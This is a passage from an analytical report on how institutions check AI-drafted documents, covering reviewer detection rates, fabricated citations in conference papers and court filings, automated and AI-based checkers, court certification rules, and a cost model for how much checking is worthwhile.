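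The effect may also be smaller for text. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people rarely missed rare targets in a similar search if they could correct a hasty answer, so some of the misses may come from the habit of pressing "no". A manager who clicks "approve" on one sound memo after another could easily form a similar habit, but can also reconsider while the memo is still open on the screen. No good experiment has varied how often AI-written documents contain errors and measured what human readers catch.

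If reviewers overrate an AI, improving it can make the joint result worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers divide their effort between checking each project and finishing more of them. Workers who judge the AI accurately produce more as it improves. Those who underrate it also gain, but more slowly. Those who overrate it can cut their effort so much that the joint result gets worse over some range of improvement. The model shows that this decline is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is.

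Reviewers could also lose skill over the years. *The Institutional Window* assumes that people gain skill by dealing with AI failures, at rate φ per failure, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI, at rate γ. If the AI fails in a share π of cases, people must work through at least γ/(φπ + γ) of cases themselves to keep their skill steady. With φ at 1 and γ at 0.1, that share is 50% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 1%. An office that adopted AI to save labour is unlikely to do 91% of the work itself to keep reviewers in practice.

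### Experiments with AI-written text

The closest test of ordinary document review comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, Epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

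Those results imply a detection rate of about 25% to 35%. If three doctors each independently caught 30% of errors, 34% of errors would still get through. The detection rate could be lower in ordinary use, because errors would probably be much rarer than four in 18. It could also be higher, because a doctor answering a real patient has more reason to be careful and may know the patient's history. There is no comparable figure for legal work. Williams observes that studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how often a reviewer would notice.

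What reviewers see beside the draft also affects how many errors they catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers: the full source document, passages a search had picked from it, and an explanation written by AI. Both the passages and the explanations made checking more efficient than the full document did. But people who got the AI explanation relied on the answers more and were worse at spotting wrong ones, though they remained confident. A manager who asks a chatbot to explain its own footnote is therefore doing little to check the source. For complex questions, the full document may still give the most accurate results.

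Human review can work well when mistakes are easy to see. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Such software often produces wrong words that make no sense in context, which are easier to notice than a language model's mistakes because those usually fit the sentence.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

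Machine-learning conferences offer a natural test of layered review, because several experts read each paper and anyone can later check whether its references exist. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each read by three to five reviewers. The AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of them and found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*.

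A few of the fake citations had a working link to a real but unrelated paper, which would have reassured a reviewer who clicked without reading. Others were obvious. One paper cited "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another listed its source's author as "Firstname Lastname". Any reviewer could have caught these by reading the reference list, but presumably none of them read it, so they all missed the same errors.

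Estimates of how many papers are affected depend on the method:

- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that roughly one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and at the conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. They count real titles with badly wrong author lists.
- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compared only titles, confirmed their findings by hand, and found invalid references in 1.61% of 2025 papers at eight AI and security conferences.

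Not all of these errors come from AI. The average in *GhostCite* was already 0.89% in 2020–2024, and 16 papers shared one wrong title for a real paper, which may have come from a website's "cite" button. But the recent rise is steep in other fields too. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that hallucinated references at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

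Reviewers catch some nonexistent references but miss others. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers containing them at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most from 2025. In 2026, reviewers for one of these conferences, ACL, spotted many such references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. ACL said a final check then found over 100 more papers with nonexistent references among those already accepted. Nobody has published the number of papers that reviewers caught, so the detection rate is unknown.

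In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 2,241 biology preprints with references that matched no known work to the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived, so review and editing removed about 15%. If three people had read each paper independently, each would have needed to catch only about 5% of the hallucinated references to remove that many. The figure for reviewers could be even lower, because authors may have removed some of the references themselves. It could also be higher, because the sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps partly over their references.

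Xu and colleagues also surveyed 94 researchers about how they work. Of the 30 reviewers among them, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of all respondents, 91.5% held authors primarily responsible for citations, and 3.2% held reviewers responsible. The survey is small, but the answers fit the conference results. A reviewer with limited time has good reason to spend it on the methods, so it is a mistake to treat approval by three experts as evidence about the references. AI may also have written some of the reviews. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote all of the text in 21% of the reviews submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026.

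Zhao and colleagues report much higher rates of hallucinated references in papers by one author or a small team than in papers by larger teams, which suggests that more people can help. Co-authors may catch each other's false references, perhaps because their own names are on the paper. Larger teams may also include more experienced researchers who know the literature, and the study can't separate these explanations.

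### Training, incentives and planted errors

Training seems to do little to help reviewers catch errors, though better-prepared or better-motivated reviewers should catch more if the problem is inattention. Schroter and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them papers with nine major errors planted in each. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors. On two later papers the averages were 2.71 and 3.0, and training made only a slight difference. In the study of cockpit crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid had not flagged.

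Making people accountable has worked somewhat better. In another simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants showed less automation bias. Holding people responsible for a specific result seems more promising than reminding them to be careful, although *Lacey* and *Johnson* show that requiring a signature is not enough.

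Paying reviewers for accuracy gets harder as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends a result by Bastani and Cachon. A reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong. If that happens with probability *p*, a fixed reward for each correct document must grow in proportion to 1/*p* to maintain the reviewer's effort. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a memo perfectly at £50, and this value rises with the square of the detection rate. The employer would have to pay £600 for each correct memo to get a 60% detection rate if 10% of drafts contain an error, and £6,000 if 1% do. More elaborate reward schemes can slow this growth, but none based only on accuracy can stop it.

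No employer pays like that, and the model leaves out professional pride, which leads many reviewers to check carefully. It also assumes that payments can't be negative. A large fine for each error that gets through review could sustain the same effort much more cheaply, but only if someone later finds the error.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a random share of the work and paying a bonus for each one caught. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. In the same example, planting an error in 5% of memos and paying £1,200 for each one caught would lead reviewers to catch 60% of errors at an average cost of £36 a memo, however good the AI became. This assumes that reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. The paper suggests creating the planted errors by altering the AI's output in realistic ways or reusing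 its past mistakes.

In the visual search experiments reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did keep people alert through a later stretch in which targets were rare. Feedback may be essential, since a reviewer who never learns about a missed error has no reason to change. The training mainly made people more willing to report a target, so an office that copied it should also expect more false alarms.

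Airports already test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, but a screener's task is narrower than a manager's. If a housing department plants only false citations, its reviewers may learn to check citations and pay less attention to omissions such as the missing water pressure. The department could also plant omissions by deleting an important caveat from a sound draft. Someone would then have to list every planted change and reverse any that reviewers missed before sending the memos to the committee.

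## Which checks can keep up with volume?

How well a check keeps up with volume depends mainly on how much human time it takes per document. A department that doubles its output of memos has to double its reading hours to give each one the same human reading. Software can look up twice as many citations at almost no extra cost, but a person still has to deal with the ones it flags.

### Looking up whether a source exists

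A simple checker for legal citations works in four steps:

1. Find each citation in the text and split it into the names of the parties, the volume, the series of law reports and the page.
2. Look up the volume, series and page in a database of court decisions.
3. If no decision begins on that page, flag the citation as possibly invented.
4. If one does, compare the names of the parties and flag any mismatch.

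Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". It gets past step 3 because a real case begins on that page, but it fails step 4 because the case is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A real case cited for a false proposition passes all four steps because none of them checks the sentence the citation is meant to support. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit, for example, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff has to show. The case exists, but it contains nothing on that point.

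Checking whether cited sources exist catches invented ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, every AI model except the weakest found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. ACL's final check also caught fakes that its reviewers had missed.

The main weakness of these checks is that no free database of US cases is complete. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, the free database their checkers used. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Commercial databases have fewer gaps but can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, which has a free national database, one ruling described the same check as "a simple search".

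A legal database can also contain a fake case. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing an invented case, *Varghese*, and attached a copy of the fake opinion to the ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the invented text, with working links to other invented cases. They removed it within days and now put warnings on rulings that discuss fake citations. But both have occasionally linked a fake citation to the real case at the same volume and page, so a working link doesn't prove that the cited case exists without step 4.

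### AI agents that open the source

Liu and colleagues also tested AI agents that go on to read the cited decision. Each agent lists the citations, quotations and legal claims in a passage and marks them as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then takes up to 30 steps, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or searching inside a decision, and updates its list as it goes. The researchers planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs and added 300 AI-written summaries of what a case had decided.

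GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official numbering. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, found fewer errors with the model Opus 4.8 (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

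False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary work, where the share of wrong citations is probably well below the test material's roughly one in four. If only 20 in every 1,000 citations were wrong, and each agent caught wrong citations and flagged sound ones at the same rates as in the test, Claude Code would flag about 76 of every 1,000, 13 of them correctly. GPT-5 would flag about 410, 17 of them correctly. These are rough estimates, but a clerk who finds that most flags are baseless may start to dismiss them.

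The agents also struggled with length. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the median excerpt had only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. A firm could buy more steps, but among the error types the researchers examined, about 31% of GPT-5's misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before it had checked everything on its list.

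### Links and attached copies

Someone who finds a source can link or attach it so that later readers don't have to search for it. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes that courts require a working link for every authority in an electronic filing. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case should find nothing to link to, and the judge can open real cases with a click. New York's Commercial Division has allowed its judges to require such links since 2020.

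Unless a court decided otherwise, the proposal would exempt people without lawyers, who account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database. It would also exempt lawyers whose office technology made linking a burden. A careless drafter could have an AI tool add the links, and a few of the fabricated references at NeurIPS had working links to unrelated papers. The article concedes that lawyers could still misdescribe a case they had linked.

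Judge Wingate adopted a stronger version after his flawed restraining order. He told Senator Grassley that his staff now print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This would probably have exposed *Cousins*, the invented decision in his corrected order, because staff would have had no case to print. The printouts also let the judge check a doubtful sentence against the text of the case.

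Attaching a case doesn't mean that anyone reads it, though. Most of the errors in Wingate's first order, such as the invented plaintiffs, didn't involve cases. To catch those, his staff would also have to attach the list of parties, the statute and the declarations.

Once a copy of the cited source is available, an AI model can do some of the reading. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported a one-line claim about it. Most of the 3,396 claims were deliberately false or unsupported. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15.4% of the claims it did not mention. The rate for unmentioned claims ranged from 3.67% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had also helped to build the test, to 48.76% for Llama 3.3.

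Part of the gap comes from strict marking. One decision mentioned a section of New York's traffic law by number only. Models were marked wrong if they accepted a description of that offence as leaving the scene of an accident with injuries, although the description was legally correct and many lawyers would accept it too. But models that rely on their training rather than the text of the decision would probably also approve a true statement of law with the wrong case attached, much like those in *Lacey* and *Johnson*.

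Demir and Canbaz suggest that having several models vote could reduce these errors substantially. A simple majority vote looks less promising because, by their counts, four or more of the seven models were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3%. Sending a claim to a person whenever any model objects would catch more errors but take more human time.

### A second human reader

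Wingate also added a second law clerk, who must review every draft independently before it reaches him. Because the cases are attached, the clerk can start from the sources instead of a colleague's summary. This kind of second check is the most likely to help. But the July order had skipped the reviews his office already required, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. Another review will not prevent a repeat if staff can still post an unreviewed draft.

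A second reader is also the hardest check to scale, quite apart from the tendency of readers to tire. *Flow-by-Flow*, the theoretical paper by Naito, treats the load on reviewers as the number of documents multiplied by the time each one needs. If that load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of reviewers stays constant, multiplying the reviewers by *κ* delays the point at which they fall behind by:

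ln *κ* / ln(1 + *g*)

Here *g* is the annual growth rate. At 30% growth, doubling the staff delays the point at which an office falls behind by 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). If the office instead requires two readers for every document without hiring anyone, each document takes twice as much staff time, and the office falls behind 2.6 years sooner.

Naito's model assumes growth that may not last, but there is evidence that hurried reviewers become more lenient. Naito reports that when patent examiners get a promotion that reduces their time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

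### How many planted errors do AI reviewers find?

An AI reviewer reads a whole document and comments on anything that seems wrong. Litvak's test compared leading models and two commercial review tools on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

Combining different systems clearly helped, whereas running the same model three times did not. But if the eleven systems Litvak ranked had missed errors independently, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all. Seven errors did, all of them omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure, and no system flagged that they were missing.

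GPT-5.5's reviews cost about $0.30 per paper, or $0.04 for each planted error it caught. Refine.ink, the other commercial tool, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 of the planted errors. It also found some errors that the other systems missed.

The price doesn't include the time people need to read the comments, and GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the comments that matched no planted error were mistaken and how many pointed to real flaws in the original papers.

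In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI. The scientists judged whether each one was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%.

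That comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviews averaged 8.8, and longer lists usually include more minor points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They often misunderstood the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of material in long files or exaggerated small problems.

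About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned, which is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer. The case for adding several is weaker because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

The scientists spent 469 hours on this work, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that pace, checking GPT-5.5's 512 comments on Litvak's papers would take about 81 hours. That is eight hours per review, and each review cost 30 cents. An author who knows the paper could dismiss many of the comments faster. Even so, if an office gives every memo to an AI reviewer, reading the comments may replace reading the memos as the bottleneck.

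AI reviewers may also be weakest on details. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made 1,164 altered copies of 257 AI conference papers, each with one planted contradiction. They mapped how the statements in each paper supported its main claims, and found that review systems caught fewer contradictions the further they were from a main claim. In the housing memo, such a system would probably be less likely to catch a footnoted figure that contradicted the text than a recommendation that contradicted it. The test may be easier than real work, because human raters thought 34% of a sample of the contradictions did not fit the surrounding text.

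### Can a review find what is missing?

Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. If that is right, checking for omissions takes up much of the time that AI saved.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test fit this argument well. Litvak also cites an experiment in which AI models were bad at identifying passages removed from a document, even when they could compare it with the original. But Litvak thinks a careful reader of the psychology paper, who knows what such a paper should contain, would have asked about unreported measures.

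Anyone with a list of required contents can therefore spot some omissions. Because the dose-formulation analysis is mandatory, the assessor of Takeda's drug summaries could see that it was missing. Williams cites a New York judge's complaint that AI-drafted filings tend to omit rulings from the appeal court that binds the judge. A reviewer could use a checklist to check whether a brief cites any such ruling. Once someone has written the list, each document takes only a few minutes to check, and software may be able to do part of the work.

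A checklist covers only the facts its author foresaw. The housing department's list might include "building condition" and still not prompt anyone to mention water pressure. Williams is largely right about such facts, though how hard they are to find depends on the source material. A checker can compare a doctor's note with the recording of the one consultation it summarises, but nobody can compare a legal brief with all existing law.

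Williams also argues that statistics can't establish how reliable AI drafting is in the way they can for software that sorts evidence before a trial. Lawyers can test that software on a sample because it sorts a fixed set of documents, whereas each generated document is unique. This argument holds for judging a single brief, but a firm that files hundreds can check a random sample of them in full and use the errors it finds to estimate how common errors are in the rest.

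### Certification by the signatory

Courts have mostly responded by asking whoever signs a document to promise that they have checked it. At least 300 judges had adopted orders or local rules on AI by the end of 2025, according to National Law Review's article on links. Some of these require lawyers to disclose AI use, and others require them to certify that they verified every citation.

*Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Ellerbe, 2026) applies to cases in Judge Ellerbe's division in Fulton County, Georgia. It requires anyone who uses AI on a filing to name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation exists and supports the proposition for which they cite it. The order came weeks after Georgia's highest court ruled in *Payne*, and it covers proposed orders, the kind of document that contained the false citations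 in that case. Ellerbe does not accept lack of time or technical skill as an excuse.

The promise covers both an existence check and a source check, but it applies only to people who know that AI was involved. Vahedy in *Lacey* and Cranford in *Johnson* did not know, so an order like this would have required nothing of them. Such an order also covers anyone who uses AI to review a filing. A lawyer who wrote a brief without AI but ran it through an AI citation checker would have to declare that the document "was generated with the assistance of" that tool, which may lead some lawyers to skip the checker.

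Florida avoids both problems. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) changed the state's general rule on signatures, effective 15 June. Everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer and people who didn't use AI, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The court also barred local judges from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had become inconsistent.

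Florida's wording is stricter than Ellerbe's about citations. Signers must vouch for the general grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but the rule does not qualify the requirement for citations in this way. A lawyer in Cranford's position would therefore seem to break it even if the lawyer honestly trusted a supervisor. The wording is also looser than Ellerbe's, because "accurately cited" does not clearly mean that the case supports the argument.

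A federal appeals court has since adopted a rule for filings that use AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes it as an unprecedented requirement for human review of every such filing. Henderson's report appeared on 25 November, so it is too early to look for results.

Signing a certificate takes seconds but does not shorten the source check it describes. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, a lawyer filed AI hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much checking the tool and the task required. That may explain some failures, but it does not explain invented cases well, because a lawyer does not need error statistics to know that a cited case should exist.

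### Have the court measures reduced errors?

There is no good evidence on whether these changes reduce errors. Wingate and Neals have published no figures on errors before and after their changes, and Ellerbe's division and the Florida courts don't seem to have either. Wingate's chambers also issue too few orders for a fall in serious errors to show up quickly.

Critics of disclosure rules point to the rising count of known cases. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that disclosure orders, bans and fines of up to nearly $60,000 have done little to stop fake citations. The count is weak evidence against these measures because AI use was rising too. Judges may also be more likely to issue disclosure orders and bans where they have already seen fakes.

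A comparison between courts with and without such orders would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one. Florida's rule could allow a before-and-after comparison, because it took effect statewide on a single day. Entries in Charlotin's database fell worldwide in the following quarter, however, so a fall in Florida would suggest the rule worked only if it were steeper than elsewhere.

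### Limits on where AI text may enter

An institution can also try to keep AI text out of certain work. Neals now has a written ban on generative AI in research and drafting. New York's court system tells its judges and staff that general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research. Bans give reviewers nothing extra to read, but they depend on people obeying them or admitting that they did not. They may also conflict with what judges already do. In a survey that Williams cites, 30% of the 112 federal judges who responded said they used AI for legal research.

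A rule for late changes may be easier to enforce. In both *Johnson* and the Australian Deloitte report, late edits introduced AI-generated citations. An office could require a new source check for any citation added or changed after the last check. Software can list these citations by comparing the checked version with the later one, even if no one discloses using AI. The extra work depends on the number of changes rather than the length of the document.

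*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to limit the amount of material that reaches reviewers without judging whether any of it is true. Naito's argument is that an AI judge may hallucinate, while a human judge uses up the reviewing time that the limit is supposed to protect. The system would therefore count things. For a court filing, it would count the pages, pieces of evidence and legal provisions, then divide each count by the median for past filings to get *x*. The score is:

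*S* = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

The weights *w* reflect how much each feature adds to review time. With all weights at 1, a filing at twice the median on three features scores 8 (2 × 2 × 2). Each feature at or below the median counts as 1, so a filing with no feature above the median scores 1, and brevity in one respect can't offset excess in another.

The institution then caps the hours its reviewers spend each week. Filings with ordinary scores join the queue directly, up to a limit for each person. Anyone who exceeds the limit or whose filing has an unusually high score must wait first, and staff verify their identity at the start and end of the wait. With a base wait of two hours and a threshold score of 1, the filing that scores 8 would require a 16-hour wait. Software can produce a thousand filings in an afternoon, but people must still do the waiting. Naito offers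 this method only as proof that such a system is possible and hopes someone will find a less burdensome one.

No institution has tried the full design. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the design delayed the point at which filings outgrow reviewing capacity by a median of three years, compared with hiring and training alone. If people learned to get round the score within about six years, this advantage disappeared in most runs. Even when the design worked, in the median run about half of the demand in year ten exceeded capacity, compared with 82% without the design.

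People adapt to such rules. After the European Patent Office began charging more for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito combines several features to make such adaptation harder. But for academic papers and patents the score would also count references, so authors could improve their score by citing fewer sources, which would make their documents quicker to read but harder to check.

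The larger problem is that the system does not look for errors. A two-page motion with one invented case scores 1 and goes straight to a judge. The cap helps only if reviewers use the time it protects to read the cited sources. It could work well alongside a check that each source exists, which also requires no judgment about content. A court's filing system could look up every citation on arrival and return those it can't find to the filer, as long as the filer could respond with a copy of the source when the database was wrong.

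Naito limits the proposal to institutions that anyone can send documents to, such as courts, patent offices and journals. The housing department doesn't need a waiting room because it decides how many memos to write. If its manager can properly check only ten a month, it can stop at ten.

The table compares the checks. The fourth column shows the time spent by everyone who must act on a check, including the people who sort its false alarms.

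| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Human time as documents multiply | Evidence that it reduces errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated existence check | Invented sources and mismatched names | Real sources that do not support the text; omissions | Low, mostly spent on false alarms | Good in tests; also found fakes that ACL's reviewers had missed |
| Links or attached copies | Invented sources; makes misquotations quicker to find | Anything nobody reads; false facts without a source | Minutes per source, for both drafter and reader | No published before-and-after figures |
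| Second human reader | Visible errors, and more if the reader starts from the sources | Whatever both readers overlook | Rises in step with documents | Mixed; better when the second check is independent |
| AI reviewer | 30 to 71 of 100 planted errors | Many omissions; details far from the main claims | Possibly hours per document to sort the comments | Tests only, often without a count of false alarms |
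| Certification by the signatory | Nothing unless the signatory checks | Whatever the signatory does not check | Seconds to sign; a full source check to honour | No published comparison |
| Limits on what may enter | Nothing in the text itself | Errors in whatever gets in | Capped, at the price of delay or fewer documents | Simulation only for *Flow-by-Flow*; bans have failed in known cases |

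## How much checking is worth its cost, and how can an institution learn its error rate?

A department could open every source behind every memo, but the errors this prevented might not justify the time. Solomon Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* offers a simple model of when checking is worthwhile. To use it, a department has to know how often its drafts are wrong, and few institutions do. They could find out by fully checking a random sample of documents.

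### When does checking pay for itself?

Lijo measures every cost in minutes of working time:

- *q* is the chance that a draft contains an error.
- *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair the error.
- *c* is the time an escaped error costs later, whoever has to deal with it.

The model assumes that a hidden error is equally likely to turn up in any minute of searching, however long the reviewer has already looked. The probability that the reviewer has found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*). If *k* is 5 minutes, this probability is 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten.

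The threshold follows from the value of the first minute. The draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the reviewer finds it in that minute with a probability of roughly 1/*k*. Finding it saves *c* − *R*, because someone pays for a repair instead of the later damage. The minute is therefore worth spending only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* is more than 1, which means:

*q* > *k*/(*c* − *R*)

Suppose checking a draft takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and cleaning up after a missed error takes 600. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes, so checking takes more time than it saves if fewer than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error.

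When *q* is above the threshold, the reviewer should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error falls to 0.85%, which takes *k* × ln(*q*/threshold) minutes.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Documents with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

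When the AI drafter's error rate falls from 30% to 2%, the department saves more than 13 minutes a memo, but surprisingly, just as many errors escape (last column). Reviewers stop sooner because further checking is no longer worth the time, not because they are bored or careless, and this cancels the whole gain in accuracy. The escape rate falls only once the drafter is so accurate that its work is not worth checking at all.

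Making drafts easier to check does lower the escape rate. If attached sources halve *k* to 2.5 minutes, the threshold halves to 0.42%, and so does the share of documents with an escaped error. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 for drafts that are wrong 10% of the time, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 for drafts that are wrong 1% of the time, because more checking is now worthwhile. An institution choosing a drafter should therefore expect greater accuracy mainly to speed up the work and easier verification to reduce escaped errors.

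### Where the model fails

The result depends on several assumptions. Each draft contains at most one error that matters, and repairs introduce no new ones. The reviewer knows the true error rate, cares about the whole cost and decides in advance how long to spend on the draft.

Lijo tested what happens when some of these assumptions don't hold. If errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the formula for checking time fails and the escape rate drifts as the drafter improves. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead of using all the planned time, the escape rate rises slightly as the drafter improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong to 0.84% when 2% are. If a document contains a short list of facts that someone can check completely, no errors need escape.

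The model's most doubtful assumption for review chains is that anyone who looks for long enough will find the error. A manager can reread the housing memo all afternoon without discovering that the sprinkler evaluation does not exist. *k* is infinite for someone who only reads the memo, but about a minute for someone who searches for the evaluation's title. For an omission, *k* may be several hours, because finding it can mean redoing the research. A department can therefore use the model to help decide how long to spend on a particular kind of check, but it has to choose the right kind first.

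### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

A reviewer who underestimates the error rate checks less and misses more errors. Lijo proves this for any pattern of detection, including those for which the formula fails. In the example, suppose more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are. The reviewer finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but ten times as many errors escape. When the harm from those errors is also counted in minutes, the net loss is 33.5 minutes a draft. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes.

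The paper tests the idea on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another model had drafted short briefs with nine financial figures each, taken from three companies' accounts, and 30% of the briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours.

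When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewing model checked all nine figures in each brief, and no brief went out with a wrong figure. When they instead gave a rate of 3%, it checked only about two of the nine, and 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, this saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of damage. Warning the model to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the review noted that the rate was unverified, but the model checked no figures.

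Every error that got through came from a review that checked none of the lines that would have exposed it. Whenever the reviewer checked such a line, it corrected the figure. Under the formula, the reviewer should adjust its effort smoothly, but it did not. In a separate test with accurate error rates, 96% of reviews checked either nothing or everything.

The experiment tested one AI model following prices written into its prompt, so it is not direct evidence about people. The paper's closest evidence about people is a study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without AI. GPT-4 therefore saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer (11.5 minutes divided by 0.245), so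 using it was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or had little reason to care about a wrong answer in an experiment.

### When someone else pays for the error

The model includes all 600 minutes of damage, but a reviewer may bear only some of them. Suppose an escaped error creates 60 minutes of extra work for the reviewer and 540 for other people. The reviewer's own threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer does best not to check. This saves the reviewer about 8 minutes a draft compared with the checking time that is best for everyone, but it raises the total time lost by everyone by about 42 minutes. If an escaped error took up less of the reviewer's time than the 10 minutes needed to repair it, the reviewer would be better off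 not finding it.

In review chains, one person often saves time by checking less while someone else bears the consequences of the errors. The false citations in Hannah Payne's case delayed a decision on her request for a new trial, while the judge who had signed the order containing them received only advice. In the housing department, tenants live with the consequences of errors when the assistant saves time.

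In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The institution gains more than the worker from success and loses more from failure. In their model, a tiny difference in how well two workers check can lead one to work by hand and the other to delegate. A more capable AI can also leave the institution worse off, because it can lead workers who are poor at checking to delegate tasks they would still do better themselves.

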